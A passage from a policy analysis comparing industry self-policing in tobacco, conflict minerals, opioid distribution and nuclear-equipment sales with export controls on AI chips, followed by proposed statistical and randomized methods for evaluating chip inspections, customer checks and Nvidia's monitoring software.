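Leybold and Nvidia both sell expensive machines that are hard to replace, and their customers depend on them for parts and service, so being refused hurts them. But Leybold had an easier job. It was looking for a small number of nuclear programmes, most of them under governments that everyone could name, whereas a barred AI company can use almost any new cloud company as a front. Its 3,500 cases in about two years were also few enough for people to read properly.

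### Cigarette makers and the European Union

Cigarette companies had a much worse record when they began cooperating with governments. In the 1990s about a third of the world's cigarette exports ended up on the illicit market, according to estimates in *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018). A manufacturer profits when it sells to a trader, whether or not the trader smuggles the goods. In 2000 the EU sued Philip Morris, RJ Reynolds and Japan Tobacco in New York, alleging that they were in effect running smuggling operations. Philip Morris settled in 2004 and Japan Tobacco in 2007, and British American Tobacco and Imperial signed similar agreements in 2010. The agreements were voluntary only in that the companies preferred them to a trial or the risk of one.

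Four tobacco companies agreed with the European Union to pay a total of $1.9 billion in yearly instalments, according to Joossens, Gilmore and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements*. They also had to secure their supply chains and mark their products so that investigators could trace them. If customs seized more than 50,000 of a company's genuine cigarettes at once, the company had to pay all the tax that the smugglers had evaded. The penalty rose to five times the tax if a company's total for the year exceeded a set limit, originally 90 million cigarettes for Philip Morris International. No company reached its limit, and Philip Morris's was raised to 450 million in 2011.

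Under the agreements, companies owed no payment for seized cigarettes that were counterfeit, and the manufacturer itself examined the cigarettes to decide whether they were. The EU could send disputed cases to an independent laboratory, but by October 2013 it had never done so, even though member states had reported 6,261 large seizures. The manufacturers classified 78% of the cigarettes in those seizures as counterfeit. Philip Morris International put the share at 92% for its own brands in 2011, but a study it commissioned found that only 16% of the illicit Philip Morris cigarettes smoked in the EU that year were counterfeit.

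Joossens and colleagues acknowledge an innocent explanation for this gap: large shipments might contain more counterfeits than small ones. The companies may instead have called too many of their own cigarettes fake. No independent laboratory tested the samples, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

From 2004 to 2012 the companies paid an average of €8.3 million a year in penalties for seized cigarettes, or 0.08% of the €10 billion that the EU's anti-fraud office estimated governments were losing each year. Smugglers had moved to smaller loads. The average seizure in Poland in 2011 was about 5,200 cigarettes, far below the 50,000 that triggered a payment. A manufacturer would owe nothing for 10 million cigarettes smuggled in 250 loads of 40,000, even if customs seized every load.

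Smuggling of the tobacco companies' own brands fell. In Italy, seizures dropped dramatically after the legal action and the agreement with Philip Morris, while legal sales rose, according to *Progress in combating cigarette smuggling*, a 2008 study. In Britain, seizures of two brands fell sharply once the industry stopped exporting the packs that smugglers had been bringing back. These cases suggest that manufacturers can do a lot to reduce smuggling by cutting off supply. But governments were also adding scanners, customs officers and heavier punishments, so the agreements don't explain the whole decline.

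The companies describe themselves as victims of counterfeiters and argue that high taxes create the demand for smuggled cigarettes. Industry-funded figures give them some support, showing that the big manufacturers' own products fell from 89% of the EU's illicit market in 2007 to 58% in 2016 as cheap brands from smaller producers gained share. Still, 58% is a large share for companies that had promised to secure their supply chains. Gilmore and colleagues argue that the volume suggests some industry involvement, though they accept that a company isn't always responsible when its cigarettes reach smugglers. Gilmore and Joossens both work in tobacco control and are hardly neutral, but much of their case relies on official figures and the industry's own data.

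The dispute then moved to tracking. Philip Morris International had developed Codentify, which prints a unique code on each packet, and in 2010 it licensed the system for free to its three main competitors. The companies promoted it to governments, partly through organisations that claimed to be independent. Meanwhile, governments were negotiating a treaty against illicit tobacco, which they adopted in 2012. The treaty requires a worldwide tracking system, in which a government's duties "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry". It took effect in September 2018, according to *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry’s behaviour*. Since 2019 an EU system has tracked each packet from the factory to the last business before the shop, according to *How can tracking and tracing systems give us a look*.

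As with Codentify, the supplier designed Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, runs it and holds the data. Cigarette companies organised smuggling, but nobody has shown that Nvidia did, and Nvidia has published the code of the monitoring agent. Even an honest supplier has a conflict of interest when it reports on its own lost products, though, and governments could avoid this by having someone else run the location checks. The technology suits chips much better than cigarettes, because a chip's identity can be checked for years after the sale, while a cigarette packet is soon thrown away.

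The small loads suggest that customers could avoid thresholds by splitting their orders. The US remote-access rule, for example, has a limit of 12 million in total processing performance. A Chinese company could rent 10 million at each of five unlinked data centres, 50 million in total, and apparently none of the five would exceed the limit.

### Tags on Congolese minerals

Armed groups in eastern Congo have long made money from mines that produce tin, tantalum and tungsten, which electronics companies need. In 2010 the US Congress required listed companies to report whether their products contained these metals or gold from Congo or its neighbours. Around the same time, the tin and tantalum industries set up a tagging scheme called ITSCI so that buyers could identify acceptable ore.

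Under ITSCI, a government agent at an approved mine weighs each sack of ore, writes the weight in a logbook and closes the sack with a numbered tag. An agent attaches another tag when a trader processes the ore. A smelter can then follow the numbers back to the mine. ITSCI supplies the tags, collects the data and records incidents such as missing tags or soldiers at a mine. Companies in the scheme pay a levy on each tonne, so ITSCI loses income when it excludes ore.

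The campaign group Global Witness criticized the ITSCI tagging scheme in *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022). It compared the amount of tagged ore in parts of eastern Congo with what the approved mines there could produce, and concluded that much of the ore came from other mines, some of them controlled by militias. It also reported claims that most of the minerals Rwanda exported as its own in the scheme's early years had come from Congo.

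ITSCI rejected the allegations. It said that Global Witness had misrepresented how the scheme works, that state agents rather than ITSCI control the mines and attach the tags, and that it reports problems so that companies and governments can deal with them. A scheme that records incidents will always seem to have more of them than one that doesn't look, but this doesn't explain the discrepancy in quantities, because a mine can't legitimately supply more minerals than it produces. In October 2022 the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body that many electronics companies rely on, removed ITSCI from its list of recognised schemes.

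The problem continued after the rebel group M23 took over the large tantalum mines at Rubaya in 2024. ITSCI suspended its work in the area. In December 2024, UN experts reported that at least 150 tonnes of ore had crossed illegally into Rwanda, where traders mixed it with local production.

Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, compared violence in Congolese territories before and after the American law. They found that in territories with an average number of gold mines, battles became 44% more common and looting 51% more common. Gold is easy to smuggle and ITSCI doesn't cover it, so armed groups that lost income from other minerals could turn to gold. The study covers the law, a temporary Congolese mining ban, the withdrawal of foreign buyers and the ITSCI tags together, so it can't isolate ITSCI's effect.

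A tag shows where someone closed a sack, which may not be where the ore was mined. Fleet Intelligence has a similar weakness if it relies on the "compute zone" that an operator types in. Comparing quantities would work for chips too. If a data centre has enough electricity for 5,000 servers and its owner has bought 12,000, the other 7,000 are probably somewhere else.

### Opioid distributors and their shared data

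American drug distributors buy medicines from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies. Since 1971, federal rules have required them to report suspicious orders of controlled drugs to the government, including orders of unusual size or frequency. As deaths from prescription opioids rose, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) took action in 2007 and 2008 against the three largest distributors, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson. Their trade association published voluntary guidelines in 2008.

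The guidelines told distributors to investigate a pharmacy before supplying it, set order limits based on what each kind of customer normally ordered, and hold any order above the limit until they had looked into it. These were sensible know-your-customer checks, and the industry interpreted them as going beyond what the law required. When the DEA later enforced similar duties against a smaller distributor, Masters Pharmaceutical, the association told an appeals court that the regulations didn't require distributors to investigate or stop suspicious orders. The court sided with the DEA in 2017.

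Each distributor decided for itself whether it was following the guidelines. According to the Justice Department, McKesson filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious. McKesson paid a $150 million penalty in 2017, when its yearly revenue was nearly $200 billion. In one notorious case, distributors sent almost 9 million opioid pills in two years to a pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. That is roughly 30 pills a day for each resident, though the pharmacy also had customers from elsewhere.

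States, counties and cities filed thousands of lawsuits. The distributors answered that doctors had written the prescriptions, that the DEA had set national production limits, and that only the DEA could see every company's sales. A federal judge in West Virginia accepted much of this defence in 2022, but an appeals court revived the case in October 2025. In a national settlement that took effect in 2022, the three companies agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years without admitting wrongdoing.

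The settlement also bars sales staff from influencing decisions about suspicious orders, brings in an outside monitor, and requires the distributors to set up an independent clearinghouse that combines their data. Suppose three distributors each hold any order that takes a pharmacy above 50,000 pills a month. If each delivers 40,000, none of them sees a problem, but the pharmacy is getting 120,000. The clearinghouse is meant to show all three the total. It is still unclear whether the clearinghouse has reduced diversion, and by the time it began, illegally made fentanyl had replaced prescription pills as the main cause of opioid deaths.

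Opioid distribution is probably the closest of the five cases to cloud computing and model access. The product is legal, most customers are honest, and a barred user can split demand among several sellers so that none of them notices. A company distilling AI models can likewise spread its questions among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The DEA held a database of every distributor's sales, but until 2018 it didn't let distributors see how many others were supplying a customer. BIS will now receive monthly reports on some chip shipments, and it could make the same mistake by not telling suppliers what the combined reports show.

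The main difference is who suffers. Cities could document overdose deaths and the cost of treating addiction, and they sued. The harm a smuggled chip does to national security is diffuse, and no local government has costs it could sue to recover.

### How the five cases compare

| Case | Outside checking | Shared data on refused buyers | Penalties | Tracing the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chips | Very little before the Senate inquiry | None between companies; BIS supplied customs data in 2024 | Small fines | Hard, because the chips are cheap and numerous |
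| Leybold | No audit, but regular consultation with two governments | Inside the company only | Dismissal of employees who broke the rules | Fairly easy for large machines, harder for spare parts |
| Cigarettes | Manufacturers judged their own seized goods; independent EU tracking since 2019 | Data went to the EU, mostly in secret | Full evaded tax, but seldom due | Possible with a code on each packet |
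| Congolese minerals | Government agents attached tags; campaigners and UN experts investigated | Incident reports | Suspension or loss of recognition | Very hard once ore is mixed |
| Opioids | None under the guidelines; a monitor since the settlement | None at first; a clearinghouse since the settlement | Modest until the $21 billion settlement | Easy as far as the pharmacy, hard afterwards |

Five chosen cases can't prove a general rule. All five became well known because of a scandal, and a code that worked would rarely attract a Senate inquiry or a lawsuit. The four features also occur in combination, and five cases can cover at most five of the 16 possible combinations, even if each feature is treated as simply present or absent.

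The argument for outside checking is strongest where those checking themselves would lose money by finding a problem. Cigarette makers avoided a payment each time they called a seizure counterfeit, ITSCI earned a levy on the ore it accepted, and opioid distributors earned a margin on the orders they didn't report. Leybold was an exception, because it policed itself and still refused valuable sales. But its system depended on a chairman who supported it after a scandal, and nothing outside the company would have kept it going under a less committed chairman.

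Sharing data produced the quickest visible result in the five cases, when all four chipmakers found risky buyers in customs records that BIS gave them. Leybold's database also worked well, but a competitor that received the same Indian order would not have known that Leybold had refused it. Only the opioid distributors seem to have built a lasting way for competitors to pool such information, and they did so under a legal settlement.

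In the cigarette and opioid cases, penalties looked severe but had little effect for years because they were rarely due or were small compared with sales. Expulsion was just as unlikely under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code. Publicity sometimes has the same effect as a fine, as it did for Leybold and the gun dealer in Milwaukee. It works less well on companies the public has never heard of, including most chip distributors. Companies may also point out that a sale was legal, as some DNA suppliers did after shipping suspicious orders.

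The clearest advantage AI chips have over other industries' goods is that they are easier to trace, since each chip has a serial number and newer generations can prove their identity remotely. Model access is harder to trace. A developer can trace a request to an account, but once a barred company has copied the answers into its own training data, they are about as hard to trace as ore from mixed sources.

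## How the measures could be evaluated

Cigarette makers, opioid distributors and chipmakers could all claim for years that their checks were sound, partly because few outsiders had the data to test the claim. Few outsiders have the data to test the checks made by Nvidia, its distributors and the AI developers either. Researchers have proposed many ways to check on exported chips, but have hardly begun to measure how well they work. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate ten methods, giving on-site inspections "high" for effectiveness, customer checks "medium" and export paperwork "low". They acknowledge that the ratings reflect their own judgement, not testing. No standards body appears to have published a way to test such checks.

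### Four questions and who holds the answers

| Question | Data that would help answer it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company carry out the check? | Dated inspection reports, serial numbers, customer files | The company, and BIS for its own visits |
| Did the check catch barred customers? | Covert tests, and closer investigation of customers who passed | Mostly nobody yet |
| Did less reach barred users overall? | Serial numbers of chips found in China, customs records, grey-market prices | Manufacturers, governments and a few research groups |
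| What did it cost permitted customers? | Delays, mistaken refusals, successful appeals | The company and the customers |

A measure can do well on one question and badly on another. Super Micro's auditors inspected the buyer's warehouse, but prosecutors say they were looking at replicas. A distributor could catch every barred buyer without reducing the total flow of chips if those buyers went to another distributor. An AI developer that refused everyone with a Chinese passport would keep out some barred users, but also many people its own rules allow.

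Even the government keeps poor records of its checks, although it should be easy to establish whether one took place. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found that BIS's case system lacked shipping records or other evidence for 111 of 157 checks on foreign buyers, all related to Russia or Belarus. Staff later produced documents for 79 of them, but couldn't find even the report of the visit for seven. The audit concluded that BIS has "no real ability to measure" how much these checks improve compliance.

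Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS also selected 642 of about 9.3 million shipments to China and Hong Kong for a visit. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), 23 of the visits never happened, and BIS's managers learned this from the auditors. There appears to be no comparable public audit of any chip supplier's inspections.

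Outsiders have little access to the rest of the data. Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically, but the government keeps the filings confidential for commercial and security reasons, as Avellar and Grunewald note. Members of Congress can also have trouble getting information. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites an earlier one in which Senator Elizabeth Warren invoked a statute to make the administration hand over information about its enforcement of the chip controls.

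### How many inspections are enough

Suppose machines are missing from 5% of a supplier's customer sites. An inspector who visits a site at random has a 95% chance of finding everything in order. The chance of finding everything in order on all of 45 random visits is 0.95^45, or about 10%, so an inspector who makes 45 visits has about a 90% chance of finding at least one site with missing machines.

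This assumes that the inspector notices every problem. An inspector who notices only one in five has a 1% chance of finding a problem on each visit (5% × 20%), and the chance of finding at least one over 45 visits falls to 1 − 0.99^45, or about 36%.

| Share of problems the inspector notices | Chance that 45 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 90% chance | Share of bad sites that could still exist after 45 clean reports |
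|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 45 | Up to 6% |
| Half | 68% | 91 | Up to 13% |
| One in five | 36% | 230 | Up to 32% |

The last column uses the usual 95% confidence level. Even if a supplier's 45 random inspections found nothing wrong, machines could still be missing from nearly a third of its customers' sites if its inspectors were poor enough at detecting this. A supplier's count of inspections is therefore of little use without evidence of how reliably its inspectors detect missing machines.

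The same formula applies to servers within a site. Switching on ten at random has a 40% chance of exposing a replica if 5% of the servers are replicas, and will almost certainly expose one if half are. Avellar and Grunewald add that inspectors should check the credentials of the people showing them around, because one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

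Inspectors who want to catch smugglers should visit the most suspicious buyers, but the results can't show how common smuggling is among all buyers. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS carried out 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable. It couldn't complete the other 94, in some cases because the buyer had no office at its address or wouldn't cooperate. The share of problem buyers was therefore 5.6% if all 94 were honest, and 19.5% if none were. Neither figure applies to other buyers, because BIS staff chose which shipments to check, and each used a different method. To estimate a rate, BIS or a supplier would have to choose some of the sites it visits at random.

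Random visits to declared sites also can't find undeclared ones. In Iraq in the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on facilities the government had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. Chip inspectors have an advantage because sales records show how many machines the declared sites should contain.

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald writes that BIS has only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and proposes that private auditors accredited by BIS do the inspections. If auditors visited larger sites more often, about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

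The 95% is an average, and the figure could vary widely between sites. If auditors chose sites in proportion to their chips, a site with 7,100 of the million chips would have a 95% chance of a visit within six months, but a site with 500 would have only a 19% chance. Smugglers could respond by spreading their purchases over many small sites, much as cigarette smugglers switched to smaller loads, so auditors would need to reserve some visits for small buyers. The estimate also implies a cost of about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a thorough, unannounced visit, but even at ten times that price the programme would cost only 0.05% of the chips' value.

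### What a flag on a customer means

Suppose 1% of a cloud company's 10,000 customers are barred. Its check flags 90% of the barred customers and 2% of the permitted ones:

- Of the 100 barred customers, it flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,900 permitted customers, it flags 198.

Only 90 of the 288 flagged customers are barred, or about 31%. The check is quite accurate, but permitted customers outnumber barred ones so heavily that a small error rate produces most of the flags. If only 0.1% of customers were barred, the share of flagged customers who are barred would fall to about 4%.

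Whether 198 mistakes are acceptable depends on what the company does with flagged customers. A phone call is a small nuisance, but closing an account can stop a business from working. The company can also investigate flagged customers more closely before acting. If this second check kept 90% of the barred customers flagged and cleared 90% of the permitted ones, 81 barred and about 20 permitted customers would remain, so about 80% of the flagged customers would be barred. The company would then miss 19 barred customers instead of 10.

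The company can find its mistaken flags through appeals and further checks, but it can't easily find the barred customers it missed. In this example, ten of the 9,712 customers it didn't flag are barred. If it investigated 300 of these 9,712 customers at random, it would have only a 27% chance of finding at least one of the ten. A covert test would measure the miss rate with much less effort.

### A study using covert purchases

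Testers would have to give false information about who will use the chips, and lying on export documents is an offence. They would therefore need written authorisation from BIS and the Justice Department, and from the local authorities for tests abroad. They could cancel each order once the seller had accepted it, so that no chips were shipped.

The team could approach 100 distributors, server makers and neoclouds. Half, chosen at random, would receive an order from a suspicious buyer, a company founded last year that has no data centre of its own and whose owner is hidden behind a holding company. The other half, the comparison group, would receive an order from an equally new company that can document its owners and its site. The team would then measure the share of sellers in each group that accept the order without establishing who owns the buyer and where the chips will run.

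The comparison group would show whether sellers distinguish between the two buyers or turn away every new company. If 10 of the 50 sellers in the suspicious group accepted, the failure rate would be 20%, but the true rate among similar sellers could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. Tests of AI developers could use a much larger sample, because accounts are cheap and the team could open hundreds under each identity.

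The main weakness is that refused buyers can go elsewhere, so the team should also send some of them to other sellers and record how many they approach before one accepts. If nearly all of them succeed by the third attempt, the checks do little to reduce the total flow, even if most sellers pass. Sellers may also recognise an invented buyer, particularly if the order is large.

The team should decide what counts as failure before it starts. A reasonable standard is that the checks fail if more than a fifth of sellers accept the suspicious buyer, or if sellers accept the two kinds of buyer about equally often. A stricter or looser threshold could also be defensible, but choosing it afterwards would let a supplier describe almost any result as a success.

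### A study of who pays the inspector

Under Grunewald's proposal, the importer would hire the auditor. BIS would have to accredit the auditor and could penalise it for not following its approved plan. This would offer some protection, but the auditor would still have the same conflict of interest as the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

A supplier could test whether it matters who chooses inspectors and how they are paid by randomly splitting its customers' sites into two groups. In one group, the supplier's staff or a firm hired by the importer would keep inspecting as they do now. In the other, BIS would assign inspectors at random, and a common fund would pay them a fixed fee. The test would compare the share of sites in each group where inspectors report missing machines. The random split should give both groups about the same number of sites with missing machines, so a large difference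 in reports would come from the inspectors. A second team would revisit a random sample of sites in both groups within days to catch false reports.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose each group has 200 sites and machines are missing from 5% of them, or ten per group. If the independent inspectors report eight of these and the other inspectors report two, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. With 500 sites in each group, the same detection rates would give 20 reports against 5, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Several suppliers might need to pool their sites to reach that number.

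Customers with missing machines might refuse the inspection or start buying from a supplier outside the trial. The researchers should include all existing customers, not only volunteers, report refusals separately, and treat each unexplained refusal as a failed inspection. They should also visit all of a customer's sites on the same day, since the customer could otherwise move servers between them.

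If independently paid inspectors find no more missing machines than the existing inspectors do, independent payment has failed as a reform. If a second team finds many missing machines that both groups overlooked, the inspections are inadequate regardless of who pays for them.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest another way to check that chips are where they should be. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already remove faulty chips, so a few extra removals should be manageable. At one American computing centre, about 0.45% of a group of 1,056 GPUs needed replacing each year. The share of chips that didn't arrive would give a direct estimate of the share missing, apart from honest delays.

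Someone could still cheat within the deadline by carrying the chip back in a suitcase, because a flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes less than six hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier company to collect the chip, which makes this harder but not impossible. BIS would also need a register of who owns each chip, which doesn't exist yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar register, under which the last recorded owner would be responsible for a diverted chip, with random audits to keep the records accurate.

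### A study of Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has introduced its monitoring requirement first for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia and then for all neoclouds outside the United States. Researchers can use such delays to compare companies that have adopted a measure with similar companies that haven't yet.

Data on the outcome has to come from outside the software, because a smuggled chip can stop reporting. One possible indicator is the number of chips that investigators find in China and trace to each neocloud, per 10,000 chips the neocloud bought. Gigabyte showed that such tracing is possible when it confirmed that servers found in Shanghai had gone to a Malaysian customer.

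Suppose the number traced to early adopters falls from 10 to 6 per 10,000, while the number traced to neoclouds that haven't adopted the software falls from 10 to 8. The early adopters' number would probably have fallen by 2 without the software, so the estimated effect of the software is the remaining fall of 2.

The remote-access rule, Nvidia's reported halt in server shipments and its advice on Chinese clients all came in November 2026, which makes it too hard to isolate the software's effect. The shipment halt hit Southeast Asia, where the early adopters are, so comparing the region with the rest of the world would count some of the halt's effect as the software's. The two announcements were also only a few weeks apart.

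Nvidia could still fix this, since it has given no start date for the wider requirement. It could phase the requirement in over a year, drawing lots to set the order of neoclouds within each country, so that those still waiting would form a fair comparison group. This would also provide the evidence at issue in a dispute over the Chip Security Act, without waiting for a law. Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the act requires it, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. The fund, which campaigns for the act, objects that the associations oppose the deployment that would provide this evidence.

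Evaluators could also compare chips within each neocloud, because the software can confirm the identity of Blackwell chips but not of the older Hopper chips. If that confirmation is what deters diversion, fewer Blackwell than Hopper chips should go missing after a neocloud joins. Smugglers' preference for newer chips could obscure this effect.

Buyers could also evade the requirement by posing as universities or trading companies, which it doesn't cover, so the researchers would have to trace those buyers' chips as well. The measure fails if diversion falls no faster among neoclouds that have adopted it than among those still waiting to, or if a rise in diversion among exempt buyers cancels the difference.

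Even a well-designed study would probably find no clear effect after six months, whether or not the software worked. Investigators find few smuggled chips, and export cases generally take four or five years to investigate and close, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. Unannounced counts of serial numbers at a sample of neoclouds would produce results sooner.

### What companies would have to publish

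Outsiders could judge the measures much better if chip suppliers and cloud companies published the following each year:

- The number of sites they inspected, how they chose them, how many visits were unannounced, who carried them out, and how many found missing machines or met with a refusal.
- The number of chips they sold in each country and to each type of customer, with the share that had reported their location in the past month.
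- The number of chips that stopped reporting, and how many of those the company later found.
- The number of customers they checked, flagged, refused and later cleared, and how long the permitted ones had to wait.
- The number of requests they received to trace a recovered chip, and how quickly they answered.

AI developers could publish similar figures on customer checks. They could also report the total number of regional bans separately, with the revenue involved and how long the banned accounts had been active. All companies would have to explain any change in how they count.

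These figures would still come from the companies, which have an incentive to look good. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) warns that an audit is only as reliable as the information it uses. An auditor should therefore trace a sample of the published figures back to shipping records and serial numbers.

Companies can reasonably object that publication would reveal trade secrets, since a list of Nvidia's customers and their orders would help AMD's salespeople and show cloud companies how fast their rivals were growing. But most of the figures above are totals, which reveal much less. Where a country has only two or three buyers, a company could combine that country's figures with those of neighbouring countries. BIS or an auditor could see the full list in confidence. Similarly, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published its audit on China with sensitive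 details removed at BIS's request, but readers could still learn how many visits had never taken place.

Privacy matters most for AI developers, which hold passport images, selfies and records of what people ask. The published totals would not need to identify anyone. An auditor checking for mistaken bans would have to look at some individual files, but could do so on the developer's own systems without taking copies. Chip locations are less sensitive. CAIS Action Fund says that a timed signal would place a chip only to within about 50 miles. It also says that the Chip Security Act would leave the data with companies, which would alert the authorities only to credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Officials would then depend on companies to recognise and report their own lost chips, so an outside auditor would need access to the data too.

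Publishing some details could also help smugglers. A developer should not publish the behaviour that triggers an identity check, and a supplier should not announce which sites it will visit or name a distributor that has just failed a covert test. The supplier could give the distributor a few months to correct its checks, then publish its name if a second test found no improvement. Smugglers would learn very little from the previous year's totals, and a credible report that a fifth of sites had received a surprise visit might deter some of them.

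Companies may worry most about liability. If a supplier publishes the number of missing machines, prosecutors could use it to open an investigation and shareholders could use it to sue. If publishing is voluntary, the companies with the worst results can withhold them. BIS could reduce these problems by requiring the same figures from every large supplier and by treating prompt reports of missing chips as a reason for leniency, as it already does when companies disclose their own violations.
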